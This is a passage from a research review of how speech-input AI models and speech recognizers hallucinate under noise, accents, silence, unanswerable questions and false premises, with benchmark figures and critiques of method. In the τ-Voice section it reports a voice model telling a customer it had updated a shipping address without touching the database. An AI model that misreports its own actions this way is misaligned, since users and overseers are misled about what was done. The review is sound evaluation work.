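Inserted silence produced the most extreme figures. When the silence was a quarter as long as the utterance, Whisper-small's ratio rose from 3.2 to 15, because its error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, to about 85%. With longer silences, the ratio fell almost to its original value. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a short silence crosses some threshold and triggers loops for particular accents.

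A single loop would also explain the 65-point rise. The 51 African-accented recordings contain only about 500 words in total, so the rise takes roughly 330 extra words, which could all fit in one recording's transcript within the 440-token limit. Whisper-large-v3's results also look like chance. When the inserted silence was 75% as long as the utterance, its added-word rate fell from 9.6% to 2.6% for Indian accents and rose from 0.8% to 22.1% for accents from England. If Indian pronunciation caused the loops, it would be odd for silence to shift them to speakers from England. Counting the recordings that contain a loop, rather than the words in it, would settle the question.

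Noise can also widen the gap in comprehension. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding in more than 100 languages and dialects, noise lowered the open model Fun-Audio-Chat's score in English from 91.8% to 80.0%. For the Sichuan dialect of Chinese, strong noise lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 62.3%. Dialects differ in vocabulary as well as pronunciation, so pronunciation may not be the only reason for the difference.

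### Accents in calls to a shop or a bank

A misheard word matters more when a system acts on it. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers phone voice models from Google, OpenAI and xAI to return goods, change orders or correct an address. A call succeeds if the shop's database ends up correct and the model gives the customer the required information. The table gives the success rate on 114 retail tasks.

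| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio, American voices | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and side remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

On average, accents lowered scores more than noise did, but the effect varied widely between models. xAI's model lost 18 points and Google's lost one. Scores can also change by several points when a test is repeated. OpenAI's clean score was 71% on the first run and about 68% when combined with a second, so the second run alone must have scored about 65%. A difference of that size makes the 4-point average effect of noise uncertain, but xAI's loss with accents is much larger than this variation.

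It is less certain that the accents themselves caused the loss. Ray and colleagues synthesized every voice from a written description of the caller. One of the five callers in the accent condition is a woman in her eighties, with no accent specified. A Bengali man speaks slowly and sounds distracted, and his description specifies speech that seems to come "from far away". A Senegalese man is in a hurry and slightly annoyed. The accent condition therefore changes age, mood, pace and sound quality along with pronunciation, and each accent has only one voice. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive.

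The success rate measures completed tasks, so a failed call may contain no false statement. Two people labeled the causes of failure in 91 failed calls. Among tasks that most models completed in clean audio but not with everything added, they attributed 16 failures to the model's transcription, 16 to its logic and 6 to hallucination. Among tasks that most models failed even in clean audio, the counts were 10, 13 and 6. In one hallucination, the model said it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't touched the database. Transcription errors seem to become more common under harder conditions while hallucinations do not, but the counts are small, the two groups contain different tasks, and the labels don't separate the effects of accents from those of noise.

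*Mind the Accent Gap*, by Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) at the British bank NatWest, uses recordings of 90 real speakers. Each read at least 20 requests from a shared list of 200, such as how much they had spent at a certain shop. A recognizer transcribed each request, and a text model turned the transcript into a database query. The task needs almost no world knowledge, so differences between accent groups can't come from the model knowing less about one group's questions.

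Haq and colleagues also distinguish two consequences of mishearing. One customer's question about spending at Tesco became "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the system abstained. But when a recognizer turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", the system calculated spending over 16 or 6 days and gave the result without signaling an error. A customer can repeat a failed request but has no reason to doubt a plausible amount. The text model followed its transcript exactly, but its answer was wrong for the question the customer asked.

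The way a system handles audio can be enough to create an accent gap. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B processed whole recordings, its word error rate was 11.4% for Scottish speakers and 10.2% to 11.8% for the other groups. When it processed the audio in one-second pieces, the rate rose to 22.2% for Scottish speakers but only to about 13% for the others. These averages include noisy and otherwise degraded versions of the recordings. The language model was the same both times, so its prior cannot by itself explain the new gap. The database queries for Scottish speakers didn't worsen in proportion, probably because many of the extra errors were filler words that left the names and numbers intact.

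### The same questions in different accents

Accent made little difference to accuracy in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Nine models answered 400 multiple-choice questions in English, spoken by a male and a female voice with American, British and Indian accents. Averaged over the two voices, each model's scores for the three accents were within 3 points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.0% for American, 81.1% for British and 80.3% for Indian English. Reading the answer options in reverse order lowered its score by 0.8 to 4.5 points, depending on the voice, so option order mattered more than accent.

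Wei and colleagues also measured how consistently a model answered the same question across accents and across male and female voices. Agreement lay between about 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some answers therefore changed with the speaker, even though the averages were similar. Having the model transcribe the question before answering made its choices more consistent.

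The accents may have been too mild to cause much trouble. Wei and colleagues generated the voices by instructing Google's speech synthesizer to read the text "with a {accent} accent", filling in the name of each accent. At least one of two speech recognizers transcribed 91% of the English clips without error. Human raters confirmed that a sample of clips was accurate and intelligible, but Wei and colleagues don't report checking whether the accents were authentic. Chen and colleagues, who made *VoiceBench*, had already suspected that synthesized accents stay too close to standard English.

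Wei and colleagues also cloned the voices of three real people, one for each accent, and found similar patterns. But with only one person per accent, this test can't separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual speaker.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) gives another reason for caution about synthetic accents. Three speech-input models tried to identify which of six synthesized accents they were hearing and were right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. They nearly always answered "Mainstream US English". Either the models cannot identify accents, or the synthesized accents were hard to tell apart.

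An accent can also help a model answer correctly. In *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of knowledge about Asian cultures, a Qwen model answered questions about Indonesia 2.8 points better when the synthetic voice had an Indonesian accent than when it spoke standard English. For Japan the gain was 3.6 points. The researchers think the model has learned to associate each accent with the names and subjects its speakers tend to mention. For the ideal listener, the accent would change P(words) as well as P(sound | words). The same association could mislead a model when somebody with a Japanese accent asks about Peru. The gains in *MMA-ASIA* are small, so they need repeating with human voices.

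A speaker's voice can change a model's answer even when the words stay the same. *VIBE* (2026) plays models recordings of people with different accents reading the same sentences and checks whether the replies differ systematically. The differences were largest when the models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. Models ranked similarly for bias on a second set of recordings with different speakers and sentences. This is good evidence that accents influence answers. It doesn't show whether accents affect hallucination, because *VIBE* measures whether groups get different answers, and two different pieces of advice can both be free of false statements.

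### Claims that the recording leaves open

*Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) comes closer to measuring hallucination. Okocha and Grant gave models a recording of African-accented English and a written statement, and asked whether the recording supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. People checked the statements against the audio. The table shows how often four speech-input models answered correctly in the main collection.

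| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 98% | 89% | 4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 87% | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 86% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 74% | 87% | 53% |

These models correctly labeled most of the statements that the accented recordings supported or contradicted, but they usually gave a verdict even when the recording didn't settle the matter. Mishearing is an unlikely explanation, since it should also have caused errors on the statements that the recordings did settle. Audio Flamingo 2, by contrast, chose "left open" every time.

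Okocha and Grant tested accents directly in another part of the test. They had a language model write statements that follow from the words of a recording, along with "lures" that a tested model might accept because of the speaker's accent. Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 95.5% of the valid statements and 41.5% of the lures. Audio Flamingo 2 accepted almost all of both (97.8% and 96.8%).

The lures often have little to do with accents. One recording reports that researchers identified 24 endangered species, and a lure states that the researchers probably belong to a prestigious Western university. A model could accept that claim just as easily from a typed transcript. Okocha and Grant conclude that models infer different meanings from the same content spoken in different accents, but they report no results for individual accents and included no speakers from outside Africa for comparison. Their figures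 show that models accept unsupported claims about African-accented speech, but it remains unknown whether models accept more of them than they do for other speech.

Okocha and Grant tested transcribe-then-answer systems on medical recordings by giving Whisper's transcripts to several text models. Their results suggest that many of these errors come from the text model. Llama-3.1-8B recognized 91% of the supported statements but only 19% of the contradicted ones, while Mistral-7B recognized 33% and 93%. Both worked from the same transcriber's output, so the tendency to accept or reject a claim had nothing to do with how the text model handled the accent.

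### Measuring hallucination by accent

Other collections have suitable speakers. *SD-QA* (2021) contains spoken questions in five languages and 24 dialects. Its tests of a transcribe-then-answer system showed that a user's dialect can greatly affect how useful the answers are. *VākQA* (2026), a study of spoken questions in Telugu, cites SpokenNativQA (Alam, Hasan and Chowdhury, 2025), a multilingual set of everyday spoken questions. Neither SD-QA nor SpokenNativQA seems to have published results by dialect for current speech-input models.

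No study so far appears to compare hallucinated answers across accents while keeping the questions and the knowledge they require the same. Haq and colleagues come closest. They used real speakers who made the same requests, and they distinguished abstentions from wrong answers. But they didn't report abstentions and wrong answers separately for each accent, and they tested only systems that transcribe speech before answering.

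A better test could use yes/no questions about photographs, as POPE does. Many people with each accent would read the same questions aloud on the same equipment. The model would also receive every question as text, to show whether it can recognize the object. The scoring would count requests to repeat the question separately from "no" answers.

The number of speakers matters as much as the number of questions. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 10% for one accent and 15% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

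n = 2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

recordings about absent objects for each accent, if all the recordings are independent. Recordings by the same person are not, because a model that struggles with someone's voice will struggle repeatedly. If each speaker reads m such questions and the correlation between that speaker's results is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many recordings. With 20 questions per speaker and a correlation of only 0.05, the number almost doubles to about 1,330, or 67 speakers for each accent. The groups in *Mind the Accent Gap* have 20 to 26 speakers, Wei and colleagues used two synthetic voices per accent, and *τ-Voice* has one.

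As in the noise tests by Park and colleagues, the cause of any extra false "yes" answers for an accent would be unclear unless the researchers also asked the model which object each question named. If the extra errors occur mainly where the model names the wrong object, mishearing is the likely cause. For the remaining errors, comparing results on POPE's random and adversarial questions would show how much expectation contributes.

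## Questions that the recording does not answer

If a recording contains no answer to a question, any substantive answer is unsupported, even if the model recognized every word. Researchers create this situation by asking about something the speaker never mentioned, by removing or replacing the sound, or by playing a recording without speech. In several of these tests, the question is written and only the evidence is spoken, so they can show whether a model answers without evidence, but not what it does when noise or an accent makes the question itself unclear.

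### Spoken passages with no answer

Nesterenko and colleagues wanted to know whether Qwen2-Audio invents answers because it fails to recover the speech or because it fails to reason about what the speech establishes. They gave it recorded passages and written questions, some of which the passage didn't answer. The hardest unanswerable questions ask for a missing detail about someone the passage mentions, or assume something it never establishes. They are hard because the passage contains related material that can make an invented answer plausible. In one case, Qwen2-Audio named Johann Gutenberg, who died in 1468, as the printer of Martin Luther's writings of 1521.

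A comparison system used the recognizer Whisper-medium to transcribe the recordings and the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer from the transcripts. If the text model could detect from a transcript that the answer was missing, the recording must have held enough information for a model to abstain, and Qwen2-Audio's invented answers would be a failure of reasoning.

The first results, on synthesized speech, suggested this. When Qwen2-Audio was allowed to say that the recording lacked the information, its hallucination rate fell from 92.5% to 17.5%, but it also refused most of the answerable questions. With the same permission, the transcribe-then-answer system answered only one of the 40 unanswerable questions (2.5%) and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones.

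Nesterenko and colleagues then repeated the test with passages read by 40 people. They also replaced the original questions, many of them written by a language model, with 376 written by people. Of these, 235 were unanswerable, and their writers had been told to make them look answerable. Even when allowed to abstain, Qwen2-Audio answered 69.8% of the unanswerable questions and the transcribe-then-answer system answered 67.7%. The transcribe-then-answer system also refused 11.3% of the answerable questions, compared with 0.7% for Qwen2-Audio.

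### The same passage in two voices

Either the questions or the voices could have caused the difference, because both had changed. For 26 of the passages, the researchers had both synthesized and human recordings, so they could ask the same 214 questions about each version. They cut all the recordings to 30 seconds, the most that Qwen2-Audio can process, and checked that both versions contained about the same amount of text.

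The table shows the share of the 126 unanswerable questions that each system answered, and its accuracy on the 88 answerable ones.

| System and prompt | Unanswerable, answered: synthesized | Unanswerable, answered: human | Answerable, correct: synthesized | Answerable, correct: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain prompt | 92.1% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, may abstain | 78.6% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
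| Transcribe-then-answer, plain prompt | 64.3% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 71.6% |
| Transcribe-then-answer, may abstain | 11.1% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 71.6% |

When allowed to abstain, the transcribe-then-answer system invented answers to 14 questions about the synthesized recordings and 83 about the human ones. For 72 questions, it invented an answer only with the human voice, and for three, only with the synthesized voice. Qwen2-Audio invented answers slightly less often with human voices, but the difference could be due to chance.

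The text model never receives the sound, so the change must have come through the transcripts. For example, Whisper wrote "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq". Nesterenko and colleagues don't trace how such errors lead the text model to answer more often. The model might mistake a wrong name for the missing answer, or treat a garbled passage as incomplete and fill the gap from general knowledge. To help explain the change, researchers could give the model the correct text of the same passages and check whether the 72 questions depend on words that Whisper got wrong.

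These results overturned the first diagnosis because it relied on the transcribe-then-answer system's ability to abstain. That ability largely disappeared with human voices, so the system's original 2.5% mostly reflected how easy the synthesized speech was to transcribe. Qwen2-Audio's original 17.5% was also misleading. Its rate was 78.6% on synthesized speech when people wrote the questions, which suggests that the first questions were too easy. That comparison is less certain because the passages and their length also changed.

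On the synthesized recordings in the paired test, the transcribe-then-answer system invented answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen2-Audio to 78.6%. The recordings therefore contained enough information for a model to abstain, but Qwen2-Audio usually did not. With human voices instead of synthesized ones, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on answerable questions fell by 8 points, but it did not invent more answers, so mishearing is unlikely to be the main cause of its inventions. In the transcribe-then-answer system, transcription errors did cause more inventions.

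The two systems also have different text models. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the older Qwen-7B-Chat as Qwen2-Audio's text model. Part of the gap between the systems may therefore come from their text models. Comparing systems with the same text model avoids this problem, as does measuring the effect of the voice within each system.

### Why repeated sampling misses the inventions

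One common way to detect an invented answer is to ask the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of words. If the model is guessing, its answers should differ. Semantic entropy measures this by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and an even split between two meanings gives about 0.69.

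Nesterenko and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen2-Audio for each of the 235 unanswerable questions. For 92% of the questions, all ten answers received the same verdict, usually that the model had invented an answer. The entropy of the ten answers is zero whether the model names Gutenberg every time or abstains every time, so low entropy doesn't distinguish a confident invention from a consistent and correct abstention.

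The measure of detection was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each question a risk score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question with an invented answer scores higher than a randomly chosen question without one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Semantic entropy reached 0.506, close to the 0.5 that random scores give.

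The researchers did better with a probe, a simple regression that predicts the share of invented answers from the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the probe doesn't need ten complete answers. At layer 16, its AUROC was 0.773. They tested it on passages that weren't in its training data, because questions about the same passage share a recording. When they put questions about the same passage in both the training and test data, the AUROC was close to 1, but that is weak evidence of how well the probe works on new recordings.

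The estimate is still rough, with a 95% interval from 0.671 to 0.863, because only 25 of the 235 questions had no invented answer. The researchers also chose the best of 16 versions of the probe, though several others scored between 0.73 and 0.77.

Probes that used only the positions holding the recording did little or no better than chance. Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the risk of an invention appears where the model combines the question with the recording. The probe might instead have learned which kinds of question the model tends to answer, whatever the recording contains. A probe trained on the questions alone would test this. The researchers also evaluated the probe without answerable questions, so it is unknown how many of those it would wrongly block.

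### Taking the recording away

A more direct test of whether a model uses a recording is to remove it. Foo and colleagues did this with eight speech-input models on three collections of questions about speech, music and other sounds. They define the text-prior rate as

text-prior rate = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio

Researchers tested the models with no audio instead of substituting silence, because silence can itself change a model's output. On average, the models kept 60% to 72% of the accuracy they had with the audio. One question, for example, asks what made the "moo" sound in a recording, and a model can choose a cow from the word "moo" alone.

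The text-prior rate, which is accuracy without the audio divided by accuracy with it, understates how much the models depend on audio. Most questions have about four options, so some guesses made without the audio are right. On MMAU, one of the three collections, a model that scored 68.6% with the audio and guessed at random without it would still have a rate of 25/68.6, or 36%. Subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing gives a better estimate of how much of the models' advantage over chance remains without audio.

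| Collection | Accuracy with audio | Accuracy without audio | Text-prior rate | Share of above-chance accuracy kept (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

Speech questions depended on the audio more than most other questions did. On the speech part of MMAU, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 39.5% without the recording. On MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds, it fell only from 44.5% to 41.6%, and on MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, it rose slightly, from 66.0% to 67.9%.

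Training on audio can also make a model better at answering questions without the audio. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU with no audio, compared with 45.5% for the text model it was built from. Foo and colleagues take this as a sign that multimodal training strengthens the text prior. The model may also have seen similar questions in training and learned which answers tend to be right.

They also tested models on fragments of the recordings. With half of a recording, models averaged 57.5% on MMAU's speech questions, between their scores with the full recording and with none. They found that just 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that models got right only with audio needed the complete recording. That figure is probably too low, because they counted a question as solvable from a fragment if any fragment led to the right answer. A model that guessed among four options for each of five fragments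 would be right at least once on 76% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁵).

A model that scores high without audio may still use sound when it is available. Even a model that processes sound perfectly would answer the "moo" question correctly without the recording, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model uses sound. A better question would use a recording for which the expected answer is wrong, such as one of a child imitating a cow.

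The same problem affects an experiment by Hsu and colleagues with C-Gate, their system that represents sound as blends of word pieces. They gave it 1,000 spoken two-choice questions and also wrote each one in the prompt. C-Gate got 57.9% right. When they replaced the speech with noise or zeros but kept the written question, it scored between 54.8% and 55.4%. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 53.7%.

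The model had little need for the sound, which only repeated the text. Its score was also close to what it would get by always giving the most common answer, so the score had little room to fall. Nearly all the drop came from questions about the order of adjectives, where accuracy fell from 60.0% to about 50%.

C-Gate used sound when a task required it. Replacing the recordings with zeros lowered its accuracy at identifying emotions from 84.3% to 17.2% and raised its word error rate from 4.0% to 97.7%. The small effect on the reasoning questions was therefore due to the test and not to C-Gate being unable to process speech. None of these experiments measures abstention, because the models were supposed to answer every question.

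### Speech invented from silence and other sounds

A simpler test of invention is to ask a model to describe the speech in a recording that has none. *MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how 17 models described the speech in two clips classified as silent. Twelve reported speech in at least one clip. The smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy", and MiMo-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 both reported "Thank you".

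Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found no speech in either clip, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash described a man counting "uno, dos, tres" before a guitar began. Gemini 3 Pro was right about one clip and reported a "dramatic monologue" in the other. Two clips are far too few to estimate a rate or show that the newer models are worse. Most models were also prompted to describe "the speech content in this audio", which encouraged them to invent speech.

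*HalluAudio* includes a larger version of this test, which asks "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about 192 recordings that contain no intelligible speech. Ten of 11 models scored below 10%. In one example, MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!", while GPT-4o's audio version reported a statement about rising tuition fees and a crisis in higher education. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often refuses answerable questions in other parts of *HalluAudio*, answered that the speaker had asked whether somebody had seen a movie.

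These scores may not accurately measure how often the models invented speech. In that example, only Step-Audio 2's reply that there was white noise counts as correct. Kimi-Audio's "I don't know" does not, although it invents no speech. Llama-Omni2 was the exception to the low scores, at 99.9%, but in the example it replied that it had no access to the recording. If similar replies earned its high score, the model may never have recognized that nobody was speaking.

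Speech recognizers also invent words. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) tested three versions of Whisper on thousands of clips of animals, machines and other everyday sounds. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech and discards the transcript if the estimate is above 0.6. The table shows how often Whisper still produced text.

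| Recognizer | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K | FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 23.50% | 12.33% | 21.35% |
| Whisper-medium | 26.50% | 14.52% | 41.95% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 44.25% | 76.08% | 21.35% |

The largest model did worst on two of the three collections. The identical figures for Whisper-small and Whisper-large-v3 on FSD50K may be a copying error. UrbanSound8K includes recordings of children playing and street music, so some of its transcripts may contain words that someone really said.

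Some of the invented text seems related to the sound. Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". Other inventions, such as "thank you" for a jackhammer, look more like stock phrases. In a transcribe-then-answer system, the transcript would not show that nobody had spoken, so the text model would receive "thank you" as the user's words and might reply "You're welcome".

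Speech-input models that reuse Whisper's encoder don't necessarily inherit this problem, because Whisper's decoder generates the text. Still, "Thank you" is also one of the phrases that speech-input models hallucinated for the silent clips in *MECAT*. Similar captions or automatic transcripts in the training data could explain the overlap, though neither study tests this.

Whisper estimates how likely a clip is to contain no speech, and rejecting clips that score above a threshold can reduce invented transcripts, depending on the model. For Whisper-medium, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the average rate of invented transcripts from 29.5% to 13.1%, but raised the share of speech recordings it rejected from 0.14% to 0.80%. For Whisper-large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 barely helped, leaving the average rate at 46.0%. The speech recordings came from audiobooks, so a lower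 threshold might reject more recordings of people speaking quietly or in noise.

### Accepting a false premise or abstaining

A model can give an unsupported answer by inventing a detail or by accepting a false statement in the question. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,000 written questions about 3,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds to provoke both errors. Half of the questions concern the recording. One asks how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell, and another wrongly states that a speaker never mentions William.

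The other half of the questions ask about facts related to the recording. Some ask for information that no listener could get from the clip, such as which microphone recorded a breaking glass. Others cite an invented reference book or contain a false statement about the world, such as that Alberta is a US state.

A grading model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of each clip and decides whether the complete reply has support. For the questions about facts, it can also search the web, and it places each reply in one of three groups:

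- *Abstained* means that the model declined to answer, said that it could not tell, or rejected an invented source, without asserting specific facts.
- *Asserted* means that it gave specific facts as its answer, which may be right or wrong.
- *Endorsed false premise* means that it accepted and built on the question's false claim, or described the contents of a source that nobody can verify.

These groups are separate from the verdict on hallucination, because an asserted answer can be true. The grader counts a reply as a hallucination if it treats an invented source as real, even if the reply only says that a nonexistent atlas doesn't cover a particular rhythm. Mishearing the clip does not count as a hallucination on the questions about facts.

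The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether the scoring separates abstentions from inventions. Soi and colleagues had people label 1,000 replies to questions from *HalluAudio*, and the labelers marked far fewer as hallucinations than *HalluAudio*'s own scoring did. The original scoring had counted some expressions of uncertainty, corrections of a misleading question, and incomplete but supported answers as hallucinations.

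The table shows hallucination rates on *MISHAP-Bench* for four of its ten models.

| Model | Music: about the recording | Other sounds: about the recording | Speech: about the recording | Speech: about related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.6% | 62.6% | 9.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.8% | 50.6% | 37.2% | 18.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.5% | 71.8% | 30.9% | 35.4% |
| MiMo-Audio | 87.2% | 84.5% | 63.9% | 68.3% |

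Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate on facts related to speech is low partly because it abstained on about three-quarters of these questions. Models with similar hallucination rates can also make different errors. On facts related to music, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 3.7 Flash had rates of 38.5% and 35.2% and abstained about equally often, but Qwen2.5-Omni more often accepted a false premise and Gemini more often asserted an answer.

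The questions are designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. *MISHAP-Bench* also has no matching set of straightforward questions for measuring over-refusal. The false claims about the world are a weak test of listening, because a model could reject the claim about Alberta without using the recording.

The questions about the recordings test listening more directly. All ten models had their lowest overall hallucination rates on speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that words give a model clear evidence to check against a question, while music and other sounds are harder to interpret. If so, noise could make a model more likely to accept a false premise by hiding the words that contradict it. *MISHAP-Bench* doesn't vary the noise level, so it can't test this.

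## Comparing speech-input models with transcripts, and looking inside them

When a speech-input model gets a spoken question wrong, researchers can give a transcript of the question to its backbone language model and compare the two answers. If the transcript is correct and the backbone makes the same mistake, the backbone is the likely cause. If the transcript contains a wrong word and both answers follow from that word, the likely cause is mishearing. If the backbone answers correctly from the transcript, the recording was clear enough to understand, but the speech-input model either didn't recover the words or didn't use them.

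Both systems need the same backbone, and researchers must compare their answers question by question, since equal averages can hide different errors.

### Pairs of systems with the same backbone

Billa built three such pairs for *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. In each pair, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the recordings for a text model meant to match the speech-input model's backbone: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. The systems sorted news items into four topics, judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and answered five-option commonsense questions.

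Billa measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two systems would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems each answer "yes" to 70 of 100 questions and give the same answer to 90. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the questions. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.76.

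Kappa counts shared right answers along with shared mistakes. A second measure looks only at the mistakes:

shared-error rate = questions with the same wrong answer from both systems / questions that both get wrong

If both systems misclassify the same 10 news items and choose the same wrong topic for 9 of them, their rate of agreement is 90%. If they picked at random among the three wrong topics, they would agree about 33% of the time.

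Ultravox and its partner had a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. Two transcribe-then-answer systems that shared a text model but used different sizes of Whisper had kappas between 0.93 and 0.98. Ultravox therefore agreed with its partner on news topics about as closely as those two systems agreed with each other, but it gave a fair number of different answers on the other tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B in place of Llama, the backbones no longer matched, and kappa on the commonsense questions fell to 0.65.

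When Ultravox and its partner both misfiled a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and 81% of these joint errors occurred despite a correct transcription. For example, both filed an item about Cisco and Microsoft under business. Ultravox writes no transcript when it answers, so a correct transcript from Whisper shows only that the words were recoverable. But if Ultravox had misheard the items, it would be unlikely to choose the same wrong topic as its partner so often.

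Some topics are easy to confuse, so even unrelated text models would share more than a third of their errors. Billa found that matched pairs shared more errors than mismatched ones, which suggests that the backbone also contributes to the overlap.

Speech recognition seems to matter more for sentiment, where 66% of the shared errors involved a damaged transcript. Losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. With only two labels, any two wrong answers on the same item are identical, so the shared-error rate is uninformative here and the transcript is the main evidence.

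Billa doesn't report how often the transcripts of correctly answered items were damaged, so neither percentage has a baseline. If Whisper damaged 66% of all the film-review sentences, including those that both systems judged correctly, the damage would not explain the errors. The news result is less affected by the missing baseline, because most of the wrong labels there came with correct transcripts.

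Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its partner, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85, and Billa concludes that it processes speech differently from a transcriber. But the backbones may not have matched, because sources disagree about which one Qwen2-Audio uses. Billa gives Qwen2-7B, Foo and colleagues list Qwen-7B-Chat, and Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, give Qwen2.5-7B. If Billa had the wrong one, some of the disagreement comes from comparing different text models. This doesn't affect the result for Ultravox.

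### Which system copes better with noise

Billa's results favor the system that transcribes first. Background voices at 0 dB lowered the accuracy of Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B by 0.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the task, while the speech-input models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on clean audio but declined fastest. Its accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the transcribe-then-answer system lost 2.6 points, so Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead to 5.6 points behind. Billa attributes the advantage of that system's recognizer, Whisper, to its training on 680,000 hours of varied audio.

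Gemini's backbone is not public, so the text models in this comparison aren't matched. Measuring how far each system drops from its own score on clean speech removes some of the difference between the text models, but not all, because one may handle damaged sentences better than another.

The voices are a larger concern, because Billa synthesized the audio for the news, sentiment and commonsense tasks and used only two of the voices in the noise test. Clear, standard pronunciation can favor a transcriber, as it did when Nesterenko and colleagues compared paired human and synthesized recordings.

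*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested commercial models on short human recordings from Common Voice, giving each model either the sound or Whisper's transcript. Neither input was better for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the sound and 93.9% from the transcript. In Arabic, where Whisper made more mistakes, Gemini's scores were 95.7% and 83.0%. GPT-4o did better with the transcript, scoring 96.2% compared with 92.7% from the sound. The recordings had no added noise, and every question offered two answers, such as "three" and "five", which makes a half-heard word easier to identify.

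Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, found that speech-input models did better than transcript-based systems in noise. The systems turned recorded commands into instructions for a smart home or an assistant. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Whisper-large-v3 followed by a Qwen2.5 text model of the same size, after training both language models on the same written examples. The noise was three to seven other people talking at once. The table gives scores for the larger versions.

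| Task | Clean: speech-input | Clean: transcript | 0 dB: speech-input | 0 dB: transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home commands, fully correct | 99.3% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 60.2% |
| Assistant requests, correct intent | 86.0% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 26.1% |
| Assistant requests, specific details (F1) | 65.1% | 59.8% | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| A company's own commands, fully correct | 90.2% | 89.7% | 55.3% | 44.8% |

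With the smaller versions, the advantage on specific details vanished, at 20.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 20.4% for the transcriber at 0 dB.

Individual cases suggest why intent and details differ. At 5 dB, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the text model chose an action that deactivated the user's feet. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly lowered the heat. It also recognized a question about rain on Monday that Whisper had transcribed as one about going straight. But when a user asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly and Qwen2.5-Omni chose rock. The speech-input model may have misrecognized one short word, or it may have recognized a request for a kind of music and filled in a likely one.

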